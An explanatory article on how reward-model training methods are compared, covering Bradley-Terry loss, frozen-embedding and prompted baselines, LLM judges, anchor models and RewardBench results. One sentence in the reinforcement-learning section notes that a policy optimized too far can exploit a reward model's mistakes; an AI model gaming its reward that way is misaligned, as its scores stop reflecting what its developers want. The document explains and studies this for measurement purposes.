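# Language models as baselines and judges in comparisons of reward-model training

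## What is compared when reward-model training is evaluated?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on examples of better and worse answers, then use its scores to guide further training of the language model or to pick the best of several answers. Researchers keep proposing new ways to train reward models, and they need evidence that each new way beats the old one. Much of that evidence comes from using other language models. Some serve as simple scorers that the reward model should outperform, some judge the final answers, and some write the answers that the judge compares them with.

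### From preference pairs to a score

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given a sentence to continue about who was US president in 2006, the model produces the right name, then goes on to governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Post-training, which comes next, shapes how the model answers. Lambert divides it into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Reward models are used mostly in training on preferences, because a program can't check, for example, which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

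The data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels may come from paid annotators, another language model, or actions people took for other reasons. In LitBench, a dataset of short stories from Reddit, the chosen story is the one with more votes.

To learn from such pairs, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the labels. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen answer has score s₁ and the rejected answer has score s₂, the probability that the chosen answer wins is

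P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

and the Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −ln P.

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the gap is 1, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

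The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same results as scores of 101.2 and 100.2. Because a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, two reward models can be compared by how they rank answers but not by how high their scores are.

The classic reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top, called a head, that turns the model's internal state into one number. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it by rewarding it whenever it picks the answer labelled as better. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward for critiques that cover the points a human critic would have raised. Comparisons of reward-model training often test whether additions like this help.

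### How a reward is used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy, which is the language model that the reward is supposed to improve, writes N answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. This is convenient for experiments because the policy's weights do not change, so every reward model under test can choose from the same answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) keeps one small policy fixed so that differences in the results come from the reward models.

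In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop runs many thousands of times. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the starting model, because a policy optimized too far for the score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. A generative reward model that only compares answers in pairs needs an extra step to produce a numerical score. Li and colleagues have the policy write eight answers to each prompt and run a double-elimination tournament among them, with the reward model deciding each match. The top answer gets a reward of 1, the bottom answer gets 0, and the rest get evenly spaced rewards in between.

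The reward model can also label pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without using reward scores. The DPO loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces each answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the policy has become to write that answer, compared with a frozen reference copy. DPO in its original form needs no separate reward model because the pairs are already labeled, but in comparisons of reward models, the reward model supplies the labels. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, sample two answers per prompt from the current policy, have the reward model judge them in both orders, drop the pair if the two verdicts cancel out, and train the policy on the remaining pairs.

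### Two levels of comparison

Researchers can compare methods of training reward models in two ways. They can test each reward model on labelled pairs it has not seen, or they can use each one to train or select policies and then compare the answers those policies produce.

Reward models themselves are usually compared on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. This measure ignores the size of the gap, so a correct pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 counts the same as one with scores of 0.21 and 0.20.

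Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% for pairs. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, sets one chosen answer against three rejected ones in most of its tests, which lowers the chance level to 25% and leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. A score of 60% is therefore 10 points above chance on pairs but 35 points above chance on one-of-four questions. The chance level also depends on how the test is run. Li and colleagues run the same benchmark on their generative models as three separate pairwise comparisons per question, and count a question as correct only if the chosen answer wins all three. A model that guessed at random in each comparison would get 12.5% of questions right.

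The common measure for comparing policies is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's answer to an opponent's. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward model only if everything else is equal. Li and colleagues trained four policies from one starting checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings and 100 training steps each, so that only the reward model differed. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the starting checkpoint scored 15.2 and the trained policies scored between 18.9 and 21.4.

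Policy-level evaluation takes far more resources than a benchmark, but it tests the reward model on answers from a policy that keeps changing during training. Those answers may look less and less like the ones in any fixed test set. The two levels can also give conflicting results. Raychev and colleagues compared two ways of training generative reward models and found that the method with the higher accuracy often produced the weaker policy.

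### The four parts a language model can play

A baseline is a simpler or untrained scorer evaluated on the same test as the reward model. In a **frozen baseline**, an existing language model with fixed weights turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small head is then trained on preference pairs to turn embeddings into scores. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical head with fewer than 0.6 million adjustable parameters, which takes embeddings of 2,048 numbers each. An ordinary reward model also has a head, but its training changes the language model's weights too.

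A **prompted baseline** is a general-purpose model that the researcher does not train, but asks which answer is better or how good each one is. Many leaderboards list such models as a reference for trained reward models (Wang, 2025, *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*). For example, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o in the same table as its own reward models. The wording of the prompt is part of the baseline. Malik and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for the best of four answers and another that asked for a rating of each answer alone, and reported whichever suited the model better. Li and colleagues use the same model they go on to train as their baseline, prompting it before that training.

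**Judge.** At the policy level, a prompted model often decides which answers are better, because human readers are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for their Arena-Hard evaluations, and *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna-Max. The same model with the same prompt can serve as either a judge or a baseline. A baseline's verdicts are scored against labels, whereas a judge's verdicts are used as the scores, so any errors the judge makes affect the result directly.

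The judge usually compares each policy's answer with one from a fixed opponent, called the **anchor model**. In *RRC* (2026) the anchor is GPT-4-1106-preview, a model from late 2023. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) it is the policy before training, so the win rate directly measures improvement. The choice of anchor can affect the outcome. In a run on 500 hard prompts, Li and colleagues had the judge compare each answer with a stored answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, once in each order. They counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the two results. Some tests have no anchor. On MT-Bench, for example, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

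Some experiments also use a gold-standard scorer, a stronger model whose scores are treated as correct. It can replace the human labels, the judge, or both. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter scorer on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. They used it to relabel other pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the scorer again to rate the policies. The scorer's preferences matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.

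Labelling pairs with a gold-standard scorer lets researchers control the error rate, which nobody would know with human labels. Sun and colleagues labelled their pairs this way, then deliberately added errors at rates from about 5% to about 45% to see how different reward models cope with bad labels. The drawback is that "better" then means "better according to this scorer". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* partly addresses this by repeating its experiment with a different reward model as the truth and removing that model from the set used for training.

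### One comparison from start to finish

A hypothetical team has 50,000 preference pairs and two methods for training a reward model. Method A uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and method B trains a generative reward model that writes a critique before judging. Both start from the same language model, and the team sets aside another 1,000 pairs for testing. All numbers in this example are invented.

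The team starts at the reward-model level, measuring the pairwise accuracy of both reward models and two baselines on the 1,000 test pairs. For the frozen baseline, the team stores embeddings from the language model that both methods started from and fits a small head on them using the same 50,000 pairs. For the prompted baseline, the team gives a general-purpose model each test pair and asks it to name the better answer.

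The team then compares the reward models at the policy level. It makes two copies of one policy and trains one with each reward model, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps. Both trained policies and the original policy then answer 500 new prompts, which the anchor model has already answered once. For each prompt, the judge compares each policy's answer with the anchor's, shown in both orders. If the policy trained with Method A wins 190 prompts, ties 20 and loses 290, its win rate is (190 + 10) / 500, or 40%, with each tie counted as half a win.

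| | Pairwise accuracy, 1,000 pairs | Win rate against the anchor, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | – |
| Frozen baseline | 69% | – |
| Prompted baseline | 75% | – |
| Method A | 74% | 40% |
| Method B | 77% | 42% |
| Starting policy | – | 31% |

Method B comes out ahead at both levels, but the other rows make its lead less impressive. A small head on a frozen model scores 19 points above guessing, compared with 27 for Method B. Method A does slightly worse than a model not trained on the team's data. The two-point gap in win rate is also indirect, because the judge compared each trained policy's answers only with the anchor's.

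The win-rate column has empty cells because the team chose not to train a third policy on the prompted baseline's verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues did with off-the-shelf models. With that policy, the table would also show whether the policy benefited enough to justify training a reward model.

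## How well does a frozen model with a small trained head predict preferences?

A small head on a frozen language model predicts people's preferences modestly better than guessing. On two large collections of chat preferences, heads on small models ranked roughly 61% to 66% of new pairs correctly. A fine-tuned reward model, whose training also changes the language model's weights, usually does better once it has enough data. The gap depends on the number and quality of labels, and on which layer of the frozen model supplies the embedding.

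### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. To build a frozen baseline, a researcher runs the prompt and one answer through the unchanged model and records these hidden states. A 200-token answer yields 200 lists at each layer, so the researcher pools them into a single embedding, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's list, which can carry information about everything before it.

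A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The score is s = w · h, where h is the embedding and w is the list of weights. The researcher fits w with the Bradley-Terry loss, as for a full reward model, but keeps the rest of the model fixed.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The chosen answer has the embedding (2.0, 0.3), the rejected one has (1.0, 0.8), and the weights are (0.5, −1). The scores are then 0.7 and −0.3, a gap of 1, so the head gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning. Subtracting the embeddings first gives (1.0, −0.5), and applying the weights to that difference also gives 1. This holds for any embeddings:

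w · h₁ − w · h₂ = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Many researchers train a linear probe, a small scorer used to test what information a model's hidden states contain, on the difference between two answers' embeddings. Because the probe is linear, its output is one answer's score minus the other's. It can therefore rate a single answer and serve as a reward. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from its accuracy whether the model represents preference as a comparison between two answers or as a property of each one.

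A nonlinear head puts a small network between the embedding and the score, so it can respond to combinations of features. *OR Else* (2026) used one with about a million weights on top of Llama-3.2-1B. After three passes over 8,000 pairs, the head ranked 60–61% of those pairs correctly. Its accuracy on new pairs is probably no higher, but the paper used it to compute the reward in every policy-training run.

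### Why a linear head has one best set of weights

For a linear head, the loss on one pair is ln(1 + e^−z), where z = w · d, w is the head's weight vector, and d is the difference between the two embeddings. The second derivative of this loss with respect to z is P(1 − P), where P is the probability the head gives to the chosen answer. This is always positive, so the loss is convex in z. Since z is linear in w, the loss is also convex in w, and so is its average over all pairs. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

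Convexity alone doesn't guarantee a single solution. If no training pair differs along some direction in the embedding, changing w in that direction doesn't affect the loss. If the head can rank every training pair correctly, which is easy with more features than pairs, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. Adding a fixed penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², solves both problems because it adds the same upward curvature in every direction, so the total loss has exactly one minimum. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to this minimum from any starting point.

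A linear head is an unusually reproducible baseline because two laboratories with the same embeddings, pairs and penalty should get the same weights, provided that they run the fit to convergence. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) reports that an outside reviewer found three of four probe fits in a draft had stopped at an iteration limit, and their results depended on the number of processor threads. Once Kirin ran the fits to convergence, one thread and eight threads gave identical results.

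The optimizer can also affect the result in principle. AdamW, the usual optimizer for neural networks, rescales each weight's updates and can settle somewhere other than the minimum of the fixed-penalty loss. Li, Fan and colleagues used AdamW and checked its effect by trying 540 combinations of learning rate, loss temperature and weight decay. Choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points. Training a nonlinear head is not guaranteed to find the minimum of its loss, but it still takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

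In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to learn one person's preferences from their choices, using embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Any two options differ in thousands of features at once, so the choices alone don't show which features mattered. Their method has a language model propose about ten meaningful dimensions, such as how private an action is, and fits the preference model only along those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, this predicted held-out choices better than fitting along random directions.

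### Cost, noisy labels and the amount of data

The strongest practical argument for training only a small head on a frozen model is speed. Sun and colleagues timed several scorers with 10,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. A tree-based scorer took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor and a three-layer network took 28 seconds. Fine-tuning Gemma-2B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, took 4,755 seconds on a Tesla V100 graphics card. In a separate study of reward-model ensembles, they trained and evaluated 12,000 embedding-based models in under a day without a graphics card. Apart from the fine-tuning time, these figures exclude the time needed to compute the embeddings, but the same embeddings can be reused in every later experiment.

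Sun and colleagues compared accuracy using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and gold-standard labels with deliberate errors. They trained on 500 to 10,000 pairs at four error rates. The embedding-based models beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 throughout. They did as well as or better than a fine-tuned Gemma-2B when labels were scarce or very noisy, and they matched it on the harmlessness data. They fell behind on helpfulness because Gemma-2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Results with human labels might differ, since people's disagreements need not follow the simulated noise pattern.

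An older experiment, from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), shows the effect of data size more directly. Yang, Ding and colleagues started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained a frozen baseline and a fine-tuned reward model on the same pairs. They tested both on new pairs from the training source, Unified-Feedback, and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

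| Training pairs | Frozen, Unified-Feedback | Fine-tuned, Unified-Feedback | Frozen, HHH-Alignment | Fine-tuned, HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

With fifty times as much data, the frozen baseline gained 1.6 points on Unified-Feedback and the fine-tuned model gained 6. The frozen baseline's head had apparently learned most of what it could from the fixed features after a few thousand pairs. But on HHH-Alignment, the frozen baseline scored 3.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model when both had only 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's randomly initialized head. Early in training, updates from a random head can damage useful features in the language model, and training on a small dataset doesn't repair them.

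Yang and colleagues keep training the reward model to generate text, which protects its features. With 8,000 pairs, their method scored 71.9% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The frozen model scored 68.8%, so their method's advantage shrinks from 6.8 points to 3.1 when the frozen model is the baseline.

### Comparisons with different kinds of labels

Some recent results seem to show frozen models with small trained heads beating fine-tuned reward models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, fitted linear probes to Qwen3 models and averaged the scores on four benchmarks. Probes on models that had not been fine-tuned scored 64.7% at 4 billion parameters and 66.0% at 8 billion. Fine-tuned reward models built from the same two models scored 61.3% and 62.5%.

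But the probes and the fine-tuned models were trained on different data. The probes learned to predict the ratings that GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash had given 18,800 answers on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. The fine-tuned models learned only from 95,017 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The probes' advantage therefore reflects both the frozen design and much more detailed supervision. A fairer test of freezing keeps the probes and their labels the same. When Wang and colleagues moved the probes from the untouched models to the fine-tuned ones, the average rose by 1.3 points at the smaller size and 2.1 at the larger, so fine-tuning had added a little useful information.

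Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, made the same kind of comparison with labels for six qualities of an answer. They froze both general-purpose models and finished reward models, then trained identical linear classifiers on each. On the easier version of their test, the classifiers averaged 68.5% with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 76.2% with a Mistral-based reward model. They averaged 71.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.4% with a reward model in the same family. The Mistral reward model led by 12 points on correctness but trailed by 1.3 points on harmlessness, so its preference training had not improved every kind of judgement.

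Researchers can also use probes to compare training methods. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. It freezes the trained reward models and trains the same linear probe on each with correct labels. Probes on models trained with the paper's ANCHOR method were more accurate than probes on models trained the plain way, by 4.1 points on the training source and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two other datasets. These probes measure the information that remains in the hidden states, which may be more than the reward model's own head uses.

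Frozen heads do especially well when the label records whether an answer is correct. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear scorer on the hidden states of the model that wrote the solutions. The scorer gives each token a reward and a weight, then takes the weighted average. For each dataset, they trained it on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each, marked right or wrong. On MATH, picking solutions with this scorer gave an average accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 52.9% for the best of six public reward models and 51.1% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scorer reached 89.0% and the fine-tuned model 88.4%.

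Guo and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states reflect how certain it is of its own reasoning. That is a reasonable explanation for success on mathematics, but it helps less in predicting which of two polite replies a person would prefer.

### Three checks on a probe's accuracy

Kirin's study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose between two final replies to a conversation, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs ranked 61.5% of another 8,000 pairs correctly. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately reached 64.9%. A larger evaluator that processes both replies together reached 64.7% on a different set of 8,552 pairs. Always choosing the longer reply was correct for 51.8% of the probe's test pairs, so length alone can't explain the probe's accuracy.

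The first version of the study reported 95.2% accuracy for the same evaluator. The two replies appeared in random order during training, but in the test the preferred reply always came first. When Kirin repeated that test, accuracy was 94.9%, but it fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first.

The cause was a constant offset in the score. Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) its score with the rejected reply first, where a positive score means that the first reply wins. The part that depends on content is

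½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

and the part that depends on order is ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]. If the two scores are 1.5 and 1.0, for example, the content part is 0.25 and the order part is 1.25. The evaluator then picks the first reply both times, even though it leans slightly towards the right one. Kirin's correction is to score every pair in both orders and count only the content part, which gives the 64.7%. A head that scores each answer separately can't have this fault.

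The offset also produced a misleading training curve. Under the old test, accuracy rose from 83% after one pass over the data to 95% after two, then fell to 62% after five. The first version credited a learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right moment. The corrected accuracy rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3% and had no peak.

A different mistake had inflated the linear probe's accuracy to 84.5%. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference between the replies and the same difference with its sign reversed, and the rows went into the training and test sets at random. A linear probe that gets one row right automatically gets its mirror image right, so many test rows had in effect appeared in training. The same split pushed a probe on single replies down to 21.75%, below chance, because the probe tended to give a test reply the label of its partner in the training set. Splitting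 the data by pair, and checking that no pair falls on both sides, prevents both errors.

The second version of the study fixed that split but understated the probe's accuracy. It cut off the end of long conversations, and the two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair differ only there, so 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical inputs. Another 34 pairs were identical to begin with, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving half credit for exact ties raised that version's probe from 56.5% to 60.6%. Evaluations of probes on conversations should count how many pairs become identical after truncation.

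These corrections overturned the original conclusion too. In the first version, Kirin had argued that the model represents preference as a comparison, because the probe on differences did far better than the probe on single replies. With clean data, the probe on differences ranked pairs with 61.5% accuracy and the probe on single replies ranked the same pairs with 60.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Kirin then trained a nonlinear network that could compare the two replies. It scored 65.6%, only 0.7 points above the network that rates each reply alone (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). Scoring each reply separately therefore loses little accuracy, at least for these small networks. Kirin also withdrew a claim that the evaluator surpassed fine-tuned reward models, whose accuracy the first version had listed as 72–75%.

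### Which layer and which tokens

Many reward models take their score from the last layer, but that may be a poor place to attach a head to a frozen model. The clearest evidence comes from Li, Fan and colleagues, who worked with Qwen3-VL, a family of image-and-text models. They averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer and added a linear head, which has 2,048 weights on the smallest model. The best layer was four below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, six below in the 4-billion model, and twelve below in the 8- and 32-billion models. In a full training run at 4 billion parameters, the intermediate layer scored 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 57.5% for the last layer.

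The choice of layers made less difference in the text results. Wang and colleagues combined six layers of their fine-tuned models and gained only 0.8 and 0.2 points over the last layer alone. Fine-tuning may already have moved preference information into the last layer, which in an ordinary language model mainly helps predict the next token. Guo and colleagues could predict whether a solution was correct with about 80% accuracy from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A baseline that uses only the last layer could therefore fall several points short of the best possible score or nearly match it, depending on the model and the labels.

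The best pooling method is equally hard to choose in advance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using the answer's last token beat averaging over all its tokens by 1.4 and 1.8 points. In Li, Fan and colleagues' one full comparison, averaging won by 7.5 points. Their short preliminary trials had favoured the last token at three of four model sizes, so such trials can fail to predict the full result.

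Trying many layers on a labelled test and reporting the best one gives the baseline an unfair advantage. Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench, so they treat that benchmark as development data and rely on two others, VL-RewardBench and MMRB2, for evidence that the head works elsewhere.

### What the training pairs teach the head

Li, Fan and colleagues used no human preference labels for training. They took image captions from the web and altered them, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one or replacing the end of one caption with the end of another. The head learned to score the original above the altered version. A program could make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

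A head trained on 15,000 pairs of true and altered captions, using a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4% on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories. A head trained on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset, scored 54.4%. Fine-tuning the whole language model on the RLAIF-V pairs raised that to 61.3%. Evidently, the frozen model's features were good enough to separate true captions from altered ones, but learning from the curated pairs required changing those features. However, the captions were longer than the RLAIF-V text, so the two heads saw different amounts of text.

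The researchers also found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs overlapped with RLAIF-V. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60–64% for models without that training data. The fine-tuned models' lead disappeared on the remaining pairs.

With a frozen 32-billion-parameter model, the caption-trained head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above the published result for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. It scored 73.3% to GPT-4o's 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench and 59.9% to 59.7% on MMRB2, differences too small to matter. GPT-4o is no longer a high standard, but matching it with a few thousand trained weights is notable.

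Heads with similar benchmark scores can have different preferences. Li, Fan and colleagues divided their altered captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, detected the change. They trained one head on changes that CLIP missed and a second on changes that it detected. Across the five Multimodal RewardBench categories, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. The second did better on pairs that test for hallucination, meaning claims the image doesn't support, with 78.4% against 72.0%. The first did better on reasoning, scoring 63.4% to the second's 56.8%.

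The mathematics of the linear head explains how this can happen. At the minimum of the penalized loss, with the loss temperature left out for simplicity, the weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) × the average of (1 − P) d

Each training pair moves the weights w towards its own difference d, and moves them most when the head gives the correct order a low probability P. Different training pairs therefore produce different weights. A benchmark measures only how often w · d is positive on its own pairs, so two quite different sets of weights can get the same score.

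A small head trained on a frozen language model may also miss much of the model's ability to recognize the better answer, so its score is a poor estimate of that ability. On MMRB2, Li, Fan and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model to judge the answers in words, without further training. It chose correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the head on the same model. The head takes much less compute because it needs only one pass per answer and generates no text, whereas the prompted model has to write a verdict for each pair in both orders.

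## How do prompted general-purpose models compare with trained reward models?

In mid-2025, the best prompted general-purpose models matched the best trained reward models on RewardBench 2. In 2026, some prompted models have surpassed the best trained ones, most clearly on questions where one answer is objectively wrong. But a prompted model costs far more per score, and its result can change by several points depending on the prompt's wording.

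### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Researchers prompt a general-purpose model to judge answers in one of three formats. They show it two answers and ask which is better, show it one answer and ask for a rating, or show it all four answers to a RewardBench 2 question and ask which is best.

| Format | Calls for a four-answer question | Ties | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 3, or 6 with both orders | Only if the prompt allows them or the two orders disagree | 50% per pair, 12.5% for winning all three |
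| Rating each answer | 4 | Common | 25% |
| Choosing among four | 1 | None | 25% |

Comparing pairs takes many calls when there are many answers to rank. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while rating each answer once takes eight.

Ratings are easy to reuse but coarse. Malik and colleagues found that prompted models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 often gave several of the four answers the same rating. The researchers award half a point if the right answer ties with one other for first place, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A model that rates everything 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

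Choosing among four responses avoids ties, but it doesn't suit questions with several right answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses this format and leaves out the 102 such questions in RewardBench 2.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if models judge answers in different formats. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that this applies to its own judge, which compares answers in pairs on a benchmark where ordinary reward models score each answer separately.

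### Scores from token probabilities

Before a model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible rating token. The printed rating is usually the most probable one, and the rest of the distribution goes unused. A researcher who can see the probabilities can take the mean instead:

score = Σ k · p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of rating k. Suppose a model gives one answer a 10% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and gives another answer 30%, 60% and 10%. It prints 7 for both, which is a tie. The means are 7.3 and 6.8, so the first answer wins.

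*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares a judge's printed rating with the mean of its probability distribution over ratings, across four judges, several formats and two datasets. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated answers without explaining itself first, its printed ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Using the mean raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. A finer printed scale did not eliminate ties, since GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs when it could use any number from 1 to 99.

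The best format also depended on the model. GPT-4o did better when it compared pairs (90.5%) than when it rated answers separately (88.0%), but Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate ratings. Wang and colleagues think a judge has to be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both answers at once.

### What the benchmark labels mean

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, has about 3,000 pairs of answers in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Its designers looked for pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. But the pairs come from more than 20 existing tasks, so the labels don't all mean the same thing. In many Chat Hard subsets, GPT-4 chose which answer counted as better. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* also notes that the right and wrong answers to the maths problems were formatted differently,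 so a scorer could guess without checking the maths. The top score passed 95% by December 2024, and the same article estimates that about 95% of the labels are correct. If so, higher scores would mostly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions. About 70% use prompts that people had typed into a chatbot and that nobody had published before. Malik and colleagues established the right answer differently in each domain:

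| Domain | Questions | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree on which answer is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every question |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, with a manual check of half the questions |
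| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check of questions with several right answers |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains. On Ties, a scorer earns credit for rating every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for leaving a larger gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct answers.

The labels mostly record whether a response is correct or follows a rule, and only loosely reflect what a reader would enjoy. In Factuality and Safety, the labels also depend on language models' judgements. This could favour related models, but GPT-4o, which helped label Factuality, scored only 56.8% there.

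JudgeBench has a stricter basis because its prompts come from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding with known answers. One strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers each question several times, and the benchmark keeps the questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so writing style reveals little about which is right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page lists 350 pairs, each presented in both orders. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about four points.

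### Mid-2025 results by domain

Malik and colleagues tested prompted general-purpose models and trained reward models on RewardBench 2 in the first half of 2025. The table shows three of each. They trained the last reward model listed themselves.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
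| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B, trained | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, trained | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, trained | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

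The standard error of an average in this range is roughly 1.2 points, so the top five scorers here are too close to rank. The two groups differ more clearly within domains. The four best prompted models averaged 7.5 points more than the four best trained ones on precise instructions and 4 points more on maths. The trained models led by about 7 points on Focus, 5 on Ties and 4 on Safety, and the two groups were about equal on Factuality.

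The prompted models therefore did best where a judge can check an answer step by step. The trained models' lead on Focus and Safety comes partly from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets, and it scored 71.3 on Focus with one and 93.7 with the other.

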